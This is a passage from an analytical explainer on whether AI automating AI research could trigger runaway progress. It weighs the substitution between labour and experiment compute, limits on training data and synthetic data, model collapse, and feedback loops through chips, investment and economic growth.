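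The argument also fails if researchers need experiments near the frontier. If each test must use 1% of the compute of the largest training run, better algorithms don't increase the number of tests that a fixed supply of chips can run. A company could avoid this limit by trying to reproduce its current model with less and less compute instead of building a more capable one. That would let it run more AI researchers, though they wouldn't necessarily be better.

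**Smaller experiments.** Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from tests that use an ever smaller fraction of the company's compute. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale is informative enough, a company can run 1,000 times as many, which raises the ceiling in the CES formula 1,000-fold. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain does not change the condition for an explosion. To change it, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, and some training methods have advantages that appear only at scale. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, call the evidence mixed, because researchers already extrapolate from very small runs but may learn little from them about what works at ever larger scales.

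A critic of the CES model estimated in an online discussion that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by three or four. Suppose the two inputs mattered equally in 2012 and ρ was −0.4. Labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that 1% more compute would speed up research by less than 0.03%. Companies would hardly spend billions on compute for so small a gain. The fact that they do is strong evidence against a very negative ρ for compute in general.

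This is weaker evidence about frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less. Davidson argues that this number has fallen worldwide over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, and that progress did not slow. But the number of researchers rose over the same period, and part of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs. Individual companies may also have kept their number of frontier experiments steady by spending more.

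**Better researchers.** Estimates from other industries cover the effect of hiring more workers, but AIs doing research could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight human AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. In the CES model, better researchers who only produce more ideas count as extra labour, which leaves the ceiling where it is. If they learn more from each experiment, that is equivalent to having more compute, and the ceiling rises.

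After discussing with AI researchers what unlimited labour could achieve, Davidson finds it implausible that the ceiling on how much it could speed up progress is below 10-fold, and doubts that it is below 30-fold. This is a judgement about the disputed quantity itself, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower ceiling. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and he thinks the exact value in that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. However, the difference is already substantial after 1,000-fold growth, when progress is 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. In 2025 he gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

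### Experiments on substitution

AI companies could measure ρ directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Random assignment would solve a basic problem with the historical data, which is that prices, staff numbers and the size of training runs all changed together. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed results from such a trial among the data they would like companies to produce, and noted that the trial would be expensive.

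They suggest two cheaper options. A company could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or it could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be easy to run but might not help much in estimating the ceiling. Doubling labour raises the pace by 33% if ρ is −1 and by 41% if ρ is 0, and few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish the two.

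AI labour makes a much better test possible. With 100 times as much labour and the same experiment compute, progress would be 10 times as fast if ρ is 0, 6 times as fast if it is −0.2 and only twice as fast if it is −1. The company would have to run the AI researchers on separate chips so that they did not use up the experiment compute. It would also need to repeat the test with larger target models to find out whether the need for experiment compute grows with the size of the frontier run.

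The closest published experiment in 2026 is the benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave AI models and 24 human experts the same limit of 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The participants designed experiments and interpreted the results for eight AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent carried out the work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed roughly 17 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. Better judgement can therefore replace some experiment compute, at least on small tasks.

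The best models need less and less compute to reach a given result, with their efficiency doubling about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores on a fixed budget, after the full 40 hours, have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. One would expect this difference if compute limits progress, although the scoring scale could also produce it.

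Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking can replace compute. They made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking during experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This raised the total cost by 53%. Compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement.

A model could save more compute by predicting results well enough to skip some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and earlier results. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

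All these tasks fit on one chip and have quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of them, two models' compute efficiency fell by about half, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The benchmark also leaves out the experiments at the centre of the dispute, which test whether a method that works on a small model still works in a frontier training run.

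## Data: human text, synthetic data and tasks that can be checked

Even with enough compute for experiments, a software loop needs data to train each new model. Language models have learned mostly from human-written text, and faster AI research does not make people write more. The loop therefore depends on how much models can improve using a fixed stock of human text and whether they can generate useful data themselves.

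### Fixed data sets a floor for loss

The Chinchilla formula, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), shows what happens when compute grows but data does not. It gives a model's loss from its number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and only more data can shrink its last term. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected formula is:

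loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Suppose a company starts with 50 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, close to the best ratio. The table shows how the loss falls as training compute increases.

| Training compute | Loss if data stays at 1 trillion tokens | Loss if model and data grow equally |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1.994 | 1.994 |
| 100 times | 1.921 | 1.895 |
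| 10,000 times | 1.906 | 1.851 |
| 1 million times | 1.903 | 1.832 |
| Unlimited | 1.902 | 1.817 |

The formula predicts that no model trained on 1 trillion tokens can reach a loss below 1.902, however large it is. If the dataset grows along with the model, 100 times the compute is enough to get below that limit. The exact limit is uncertain because the formula predicts the loss of large training runs poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors grow with the gap in compute between the runs used to fit it and the run it predicts.

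Algorithms that help a model learn more from each token reduce the minimum amount of data needed for training, but those that only save compute do not. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most past algorithmic progress let models learn more from the same data. If that argument is right, data is less likely to become a bottleneck.

### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that language models will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's summary of the study, which has the same title, gives a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock.

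In 2022 the same group wrongly forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock of good text about five times as large. Models also turned out to be able to learn from the same text several times, which raised the estimate by another factor of 2 to 5.

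The date also depends on how companies train. Epoch AI calculates that the stock would be enough for a run of 5 × 10^28 operations at the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. But companies often train smaller models on more data, because small models are cheaper to run. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, frontier models use up to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio. At 100 times that ratio, a run of only 10^26 operations would need about 180 trillion tokens, more than half the estimated stock, instead of 18 trillion.

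Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year and that the largest public collections of text are about ten times the size of the largest training sets. At that rate, the largest training sets would match those collections in size in 21 months. Companies could still make progress after that by training larger models on the same text, which Epoch AI calculates would bring gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute before they levelled off.

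### Models that write, filter and grade data

Models already help make the training data for their successors. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean language model with 8.2 trillion training tokens. Its developers used a model to extract text from PDF files, other models to filter documents for quality, and stronger open-source models to write synthetic data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a training set that includes rewritten web pages, corrected solutions to existing problems, and new tasks for which models wrote both the problems and the solutions.

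This is a feedback loop in its own right, because a better model can write and select better data. Its strength depends on how much the new data is worth. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, express this as *effective data*:

effective data = D + η × D′

D is the amount of fresh human text, and D′ is the amount of text derived from it, for example by repeating or paraphrasing it. The discount factor η is 1 if a derived token is as useful as a fresh one and 0 if it is useless. Effective data replaces D in the Chinchilla formula.

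Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters to measure η. It fell as the model became larger, as the amount of fresh text per parameter rose, and as derived text piled up. They describe the last effect with this formula:

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

Here r is D′ divided by D. Derived text can never be worth more than R* times the fresh text, however much of it a company adds.

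For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, the fit puts R*, the most that repetition can add as a multiple of the fresh data, at about 4. Four extra passes over the text are then worth 30 billion fresh tokens, 16 are worth 47 billion, and no number of passes is worth more than 48 billion. Paraphrases are worth at most about 9 billion. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the formula gives ceilings of 1.5 times the fresh data for repetition and 0.03 times for paraphrases, although this goes well beyond the sizes tested.

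These results qualify the popular rule that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) traces this rule to a 2023 study. Qin and colleagues expect the rule to hold only for models with around 3 billion parameters and a compute-optimal amount of data. Larger models should make fewer passes.

The discount also depends on the model that writes the derived text. Qin and colleagues used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters and fixed instructions. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, instead trained the writing model, rewarding it for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source document, and covering what the new model had not yet learned. They gave three new models only a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of human text. With the rewritten text, these models performed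 as if they had 3.4 to 5.2 times as much data as repetition alone could provide. The two larger ones did better than models trained on an equal amount of fresh text. However, the writing model had learned from far more text than the experiment allowed, so some outside knowledge may have entered the rewritten text despite the reward for faithfulness.

Five times as much effective data would lower the loss floor in the earlier example from 1.902 to 1.864. This is a substantial gain, but it happens only once, so effective data must keep growing for the loss to keep falling.

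### Model collapse

Training each model on the output of its predecessor can make the models worse, a problem called model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. According to Yu and Xiong's summary of the finding, repeated training on synthetic data erodes the tails of the distribution, which contain the rarest material.

Chance alone can reduce diversity when models train on their predecessors' output. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of documents, and each new model trains on 100 documents that its predecessor wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case a model that imitates them exactly will never use it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) derives the general rule for this simplified case. If each generation copies the frequencies in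 a sample of n documents, it loses on average 1/n of the remaining diversity. With 100 documents per generation, an average of 63% of the diversity is gone after 100 generations. Real training sets are so large that this effect would be tiny, but successors can also copy a model's systematic errors.

The usual reply is that developers can keep training on human data. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues analyse, each generation learns from a mixture of human data and the previous model's output. If human data makes up 10% of every mixture, 35% of an initial distortion remains after 10 generations and about 1% after 44. The distortion still disappears if the human share falls towards zero slowly enough, as it does with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which fall too fast, half of the distortion never disappears.

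Mixing in human data therefore prevents decline but does not by itself bring progress, because the best possible outcome in this calculation is a perfect copy of the human distribution.

Experiments with repeated self-training are consistent with this. Yu and Xiong found no collapse over several rounds of rewriting, but the gains stopped after the third. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models which revise their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation in which revision improved style more than accuracy and made the drafts more like the reviser's own writing.

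### Why self-imitation has no direction

Zenil and colleagues offer a short proof that a model cannot improve by imitating itself. Let Q be the distribution of texts that a model produces, and R the distribution of a successor that trains on them. The successor's average loss is:

loss = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's output. It measures how unpredictable that output is, and the successor cannot change it. KL(Q‖R) measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the successor is an exact copy of the old model.

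The proof assumes unlimited samples, perfect training, and no goal other than imitation. With limited samples, the successor will drift away from the old model, but nothing ensures that it improves. If some other goal does lead to improvement, Zenil and colleagues count that goal as part of the loop and ask where it comes from. When one family of models writes the answers, sets the targets and grades the results, a rising score may only mean that the models agree with each other more.

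Zenil and colleagues also cite the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that no amount of processing can extract more information about the outside world than the data contains. This limit is weaker than it seems, because processing can make hidden information usable. For example, a large number already determines its prime factors, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. They accept that a system with no new data could still discover a great deal this way.

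The paper's subtitle goes further, claiming that the singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis". This broad term covers any system, including a neural network, that builds and tests explicit programs, equations or hypotheses. Zenil and colleagues say that frontier developers already use such methods, and give Fable and Astra as examples. Their argument against unlimited growth through pure self-imitation is convincing, but it does not establish a limit for systems that test what they generate.

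### What an automatic check adds

Checking a model's answers before training a successor on them can make the successor better than the original. Suppose a model solves a certain type of mathematics problem 20% of the time. A successor that imitates all its answers will also be right 20% of the time. If a program first removes the wrong answers, the successor learns only from correct ones and can be right far more often. The old model wrote all the training data, but the program supplied the information about which answers were correct.

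In games, code and formal mathematics, a computer can check a model's output. A Go program can generate every game it learns from, because the rules decide who won. A computer can run code to see whether it passes its tests and how long it takes. A proof checker can reject invalid proofs. Zenil and colleagues note that in all three fields, the share of human-made data can approach zero while outside checks still correct the model.

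The model must sometimes succeed, or it will have no correct answers to imitate. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Once a model solves every problem in a set, it can learn little more from that set, so training also needs a supply of harder problems.

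Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improvement from strongest, formal proof checkers, to weakest, a model's evaluation of its own work. They find that the strongest demonstrated improvements come with the strongest signals. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Models that train on their own judgements also learn to exploit flaws in those judgements.

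Many valuable tasks can't be checked easily and reliably. No program can establish whether a company's strategy is sound, and the strategy's results may take years to appear and still be ambiguous. In an unfamiliar area of science, researchers first have to decide what to measure and which experiment would distinguish two theories. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could get past the shortage of human text by learning from their own actions in simulations and the real world. That would supply new information, but real experiments take time, and simulations are useful only to the extent that they represent the world accurately.

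Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of AI research where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes many.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

If AI improves fastest at tasks with automatic checks, the software loop could accelerate while most other abilities do not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. For broad capabilities to accelerate along with efficiency, the following must hold:

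s + n + x > 1

The terms have the following meanings:

- s is the direct effect of efficiency on its own improvement, or the percentage by which 1% more efficiency speeds up algorithmic progress with narrow capabilities unchanged.
- n is the effect through narrow capabilities. It is the elasticity of narrow capabilities with respect to efficiency, multiplied by the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to narrow capabilities.
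- x is the *superelasticity*. If 1% more efficiency raises broad capabilities by some percentage, x is how much that percentage itself changes, in percent, when efficiency rises by 1%.

Efficiency growth speeds up if s + n exceeds 1. Suppose s + n is 1.2, but x is −0.3 because efficiency helps less and less with broad tasks, so s + n + x is 0.9. By the time efficiency has risen 1,000-fold, it is growing four times as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities are growing only half as fast as they were. Cunningham and colleagues think x could be negative if a lack of data holds back broad capabilities.

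Their best guess for x is nevertheless close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with the logarithm of compute across many orders of magnitude. But benchmarks can only include tasks whose answers someone can grade, so the index probably underrepresents the hard-to-grade tasks on which progress might be slowing.

Mathematics is the best test case so far. Genewein and colleagues list several AI results from 2026. AI systems proved that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. In both cases a computer checked the proof. OpenAI's systems also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single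 batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

This is what one would expect if automatic checks drive progress, but it does not establish a narrow acceleration. The results show how capable AI has become at mathematics, whereas the condition concerns growth rates with outside inputs held fixed, and companies were adding compute throughout. Success in mathematics also does not necessarily strengthen the loop. A theorem about fluids does not make training cheaper, though a faster way to multiply matrices, which is also on the list, might, because training consists largely of such multiplications.

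The results also give some reason to expect progress to spread beyond checkable tasks. Some of the manuscripts came without Lean proofs, so the models can evidently write mathematics in ordinary prose, without a program to check each line. Cunningham and colleagues, too, think progress on checkable tasks may spill over into others. But a proof checker cannot be used to determine which theorems are worth proving. AI-generated ideas for new uses of existing drugs, also on the list, still need laboratory and clinical tests.

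### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. His main example is the Chinese model Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that developers test.

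*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* contains little hard evidence, as Millidge admits, but it proposes testing its claim by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports such an experiment, using model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 operations. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The reported combined gain was 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over six years. This is less than the 44 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because they overlapped.

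The experiment supports Millidge for small models, but frontier runs use millions of times more compute. The essay itself warns that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text too. Many improvements in model design also mainly keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that a small experiment cannot show. Anson Ho points out in his essay for Epoch AI that some studies of efficiency still find very fast progress even though they try to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on other models' outputs.

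If Millidge is right, the effect on the software loop depends on where the better data comes from. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same collection of web pages, and even the best possible selection is limited by what the collection contains. Data accounted for about two thirds of the experiment's combined gain on a logarithmic scale. If that share held at the frontier, and gains from data stopped while research effort kept growing as before, an r of 1.4 would fall to about 0.5.

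On the other hand, AI may be well suited to improving training data. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observes that automated researchers could have found many past improvements by experiment, training small models on different selections of text and keeping whichever selection works best. Automating research might then speed up improvements in data considerably, at least until the selections stop getting better.

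People make much of the newest data specifically for training. Millidge describes companies paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and building copies of websites in which models can practise. He takes the need for so much human effort as a sign that current models still lack an essential ability to learn, and expects progress by this route to be slow and expensive. This expert work comes from outside the software loop, so estimates of r that leave it out of research effort are too high. Any acceleration that needs ever more of it can sustain itself only if AI earns the money to pay for it.

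## Chips and investment: the loop through money

Companies can spend the money that AI earns or attracts on chips as well as data. In the software loop, computing power stays fixed, but over several years companies can design better chips, make more of them and use this money to pay for both. Each step is another way for gains in AI capability to lead to further gains, though each takes longer than a change to software.

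| Loop | What better AI changes | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | How much work each new chip does | About two years between Nvidia's main generations |
| Chip production | How many chips factories make | Months on existing production lines, two to four years for a new factory |
| Investment | How much money goes into chips and data centres | Almost none for investors' expectations, then a quarter or more before a purchased chip is running |

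Gains from chip design and production multiply. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power shipped doubled. The average chip therefore had about 21% more computing power. The figures do not show how much AI contributed to either gain.

Chip research also seems to have higher returns than software research. The estimates of r for chips given earlier were between 5 and 7, so the loop through chip design would easily pass the threshold of one if AI did all the research. But a new design adds no computing power until a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them.

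Jafari and colleagues model this wait as a backlog of orders, of which suppliers deliver a fixed fraction each year. If companies order new chips each year equal to half of those they already have, and delivery is instant, their stock grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year. If the average order waits two years, the stock grows at about 31%. A longer wait slows the loop but doesn't stop it. However, any fixed minimum wait rules out infinite growth by a definite date, as a fixed minimum generation time does.

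### How weak loops combine

Better software makes chip research faster, and more chips make software research faster, so testing each loop separately could miss a runaway. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for the whole network of loops. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the first step is to list the elasticities in a matrix, or grid of numbers. Here is a made-up case with two quantities:

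| | 1% more software efficiency | 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| Speed of compute growth | +0.5% | +0.6% |

Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix exceeds 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a particular mix of quantities while leaving their proportions unchanged. Here the mix is equal percentage increases in software efficiency and compute. If both rise by 1%, the speed at which each grows rises by 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1%, so the eigenvalue is 1.1. Growth rates go up because the speeds rise by more than the levels. With cross effects of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the eigenvalue is 0.9 and growth rates fall.

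Neither loop comes close to running away alone, because each has a feedback exponent of only 0.6. Suppose software efficiency and compute both start at 1 and initially grow at 50% a year. If compute then stays fixed, software efficiency reaches about 16 after ten years. With cross effects of 0.3, both reach 58 in that time. With cross effects of 0.5, both reach 1,024 after ten years and become infinite after 20, just as a single quantity with p = 1.1 would.

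The cross effects can differ in size. When both own effects are below 1, the eigenvalue exceeds 1 if the product of the cross effects is larger than the product of the own effects' shortfalls from 1. Each shortfall here is 0.4, so the product of the cross effects must exceed 0.16. Cross effects of 1.0 and 0.2 are enough, since their product is 0.2. If either cross effect is zero, the eigenvalue stays below 1 however large the other is, because a change in one quantity can't feed back to it through the other.

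Economists had already studied this kind of feedback. Cunningham and colleagues trace their field to Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), whose *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* derived conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or explode. Davidson and colleagues extend the approach to many research sectors that affect one another, and add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. The economic model *GATE* (2025) includes a similar loop, in which investment increases effective compute, more effective compute automates more work, and the resulting output funds further investment.

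### What the calibration shows

In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Simulated growth then becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

The rule for cross effects helps to explain why as little as 5% could matter. If software's own effect were 0.95 and compute's were 0.6, the product of the shortfalls would be only 0.02 (0.05 × 0.4), and the product of two cross effects of 0.15 each would exceed it. A small amount of automation elsewhere can therefore complete a loop that is already near the threshold. For the same reason, the result is sensitive to small errors in the elasticities. In the earlier example, lowering the exponent from 1.2 to 1.1 moved the blow-up from year 10 to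 year 20.

The simulation also starts from full automation of software research, which no company has achieved. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds an objection to standard growth models in general, which assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. For that to hold, people or AI systems must be able to divide research into a growing number of useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The essay argues that this is implausible for the enormous numbers of researchers that automation would bring. It still describes an explosion as likely, but argues that the usual evidence for one is weaker than it looks.

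### Putting money into the condition

Cunningham and colleagues show that, when income buys compute and data, the eigenvalue condition becomes a sum of three terms. Growth accelerates if they add up to more than 1:

- The software loop, with the same strength as before.
- The loop through training. Its strength is the elasticity of income with respect to capability, multiplied by the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute and data.
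- The loop through research compute. If efficiency raises capability as much as extra training compute does, its strength is the elasticity of income with respect to effective compute, multiplied by r and by the weight of compute in research effort.

"Income" can mean the output of a whole economy or the revenue of one company. The loop is easy to observe in a single company because it can buy more chips when it earns more, without much effect on their price.

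A crude calculation suggests how strong these loops are. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, while effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. If capability caused all the revenue growth, the elasticity of income with respect to effective compute would be ln 3/ln 10, or 0.48. Leaving data aside, that is the strength of the loop through training. With r = 1 and compute making up two thirds of research effort, the loop through research compute adds 0.32. The two loops would then contribute 0.8, and the software loop would need to supply only 0.2 to bring the total to 1.

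This is probably much too high. Some of the revenue came from customers who were slow to adopt abilities that models already had, and from sales staff and advertising. The sum also assumes that 1% more income always buys 1% more compute, which is false when extra demand raises prices. Jafari and colleagues let the price of chips rise with the number that companies order. If the price eventually rises in proportion to orders, doubling the money spent buys only 41% more chips. Both economic loops are then half as strong, and the software loop must supply 0.6 instead of 0.2.

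### When capital itself can run away

Jafari and colleagues also ask whether capital alone could grow without limit. They start from this equation, with the symbols slightly changed:

dK/dt = b × K^ζ − δ × K − χ

K is the capital available for AI, and b sets how much of it earns returns to reinvest. δ is the rate at which equipment loses value, and χ is the cost of operating AI systems and complying with regulations. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures returns to scale. If ζ is 1.2, a company with twice the capital earns and reinvests about 2.3 times as much.

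Capital can become infinite in finite time only if ζ exceeds 1 and the starting capital is large enough. Suppose ζ is 1.2, b is 0.5, δ is 0.3 and χ is zero. A company that starts with 1 unit of capital reaches infinite capital after about 15 years. One that starts with 0.05 units shrinks because its equipment loses value faster than the company can reinvest.

They then replace ζ with a more detailed account of where the money comes from. Companies reinvest profits and raise outside money, which has a cost and cannot exceed a fixed multiple of their existing capital. Expanding faster costs more per chip, and larger orders raise prices. Jafari and colleagues conclude that under these conditions capital can grow no faster than exponentially. Suppose outside finance can add at most 50% a year to a company's capital, raising it costs 10% of the amount raised, and equipment loses 30% of its value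 each year. Capital can then grow by at most 15% a year plus whatever profits add.

The conclusion holds only if capability stops making each unit of capital more profitable. The proof assumes that profit rises less than proportionally with capital, which is reasonable at a given level of capability. But in the paper's model, better AI can also raise profit directly, and the proof leaves out this effect, which is the part of the loop that matters most for runaway growth. If profit per chip doubled every year, reinvested profits could make capital grow faster than any exponential.

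Applying the result to capability leaves another gap. Their total exponent should use the response of compute to *capability*, but they use the response of compute to *capital*. The two are equal only if 1% more capability brings 1% more capital.

The limit on outside finance is also doubtful in the short run. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their research with money from investors, who respond more to expected profits than to current ones. An impressive model can therefore raise a company's budget long before the model earns anything, and the budget can fall after a disappointing model even while capability is still rising.

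Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to proceed in steps. They might pay for a tenfold increase in compute and look at the returns before deciding on the next one, because a single thousandfold increase would be a very expensive mistake if it failed. Investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. If investment proceeds in steps, the growth rate of compute depends on how long each step takes. Compute grows 3.2-fold a year if a tenfold step takes two years, but only 2.2-fold a year if larger projects stretch the step to three years, even if investors are just as willing to pay.

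### How fast the chip supply is growing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

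If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips less than a year old will make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold, so improved designs can spread quickly through the world's stock once factories produce them. But there is no sign in the sales growth that the loop through money has begun to accelerate. A self-sustaining acceleration in compute would raise the growth rate, which instead fell after 2023 and has been steady or falling since.

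A company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply if the company takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of 20 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, had been sold by the end of 2025 and that 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. If their compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double annually, and they would need every AI chip in the world within about two years. Researchers in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* expected the fivefold pace of scaling to slow within two years and thought it probably already had.

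Rising prices are another sign that the supply of compute is not keeping up with demand. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd writes that the rental price of computing power used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. He expects the price to move towards the value of the work that AI can do with it. An H100 rented for around $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so he thinks the price could rise much further if AI becomes nearly as capable as office workers who earn $50 an hour. High prices encourage companies to build data centres, but until those open, the same budget buys less compute.

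Local opposition has been a smaller obstacle so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years.

### Revenue and investors' money

AI developers' revenue has grown faster than the chip supply. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The combined growth rate could have risen without either main company growing faster, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was increasing. Todd therefore asked whether Anthropic would keep its pace once it had caught up.

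Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026, a pace that would multiply it 81-fold in a year. Todd thought this pace was unlikely to last, because there wasn't enough compute to meet demand and Anthropic could raise its prices only so far. In that case, a chip shortage would be slowing growth in the revenue meant to pay for more chips. If Anthropic's growth fell to three- to fourfold a year, like OpenAI's, their combined revenue would grow at that rate too, and the apparent acceleration would end.

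Despite this growth, investors supply more of the companies' budgets than customers do. The investment loop is operating, but it depends largely on investors expecting revenue to keep multiplying.

### The limit set by the economy

No industry can grow much faster than the economy forever. Cunningham and colleagues describe the danger for AI as "running out of GDP" (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces). While AI is a small part of the economy, spending on it can outpace GDP by taking a larger share. Once that share stops rising, spending can grow only as fast as the economy.

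Suppose companies spend $700 billion a year on AI chips and data centres, a little over 2% of the roughly $32 trillion annual output of the United States. If this spending grew by 80% a year, it would pass 10% of today's output in about two and a half years and exceed all of it in about six and a half. Companies can also draw on other countries' output, but counting the whole world economy would delay that point by only a little over two years.

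Suppose the share of the economy spent on compute stops rising, the economy grows by 3% a year, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. Compute would then grow about 1.55-fold a year instead of the current 2.5-fold, which is slightly less than half as fast on a logarithmic scale.

AI could lift this limit in two ways. It could make chips cheaper more quickly, through the design and production loops, or it could make the economy grow faster. If chip prices kept improving at the same rate as before, the economy would have to grow by 67% a year for compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. AI's present effects are far smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average,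 the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

These figures may understate the benefits. Another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that consumers value AI chatbots at considerably more than the companies earn from them. But the companies can't spend this extra value on chips, so it adds nothing directly to the investment loop.

### What slower compute growth would cost

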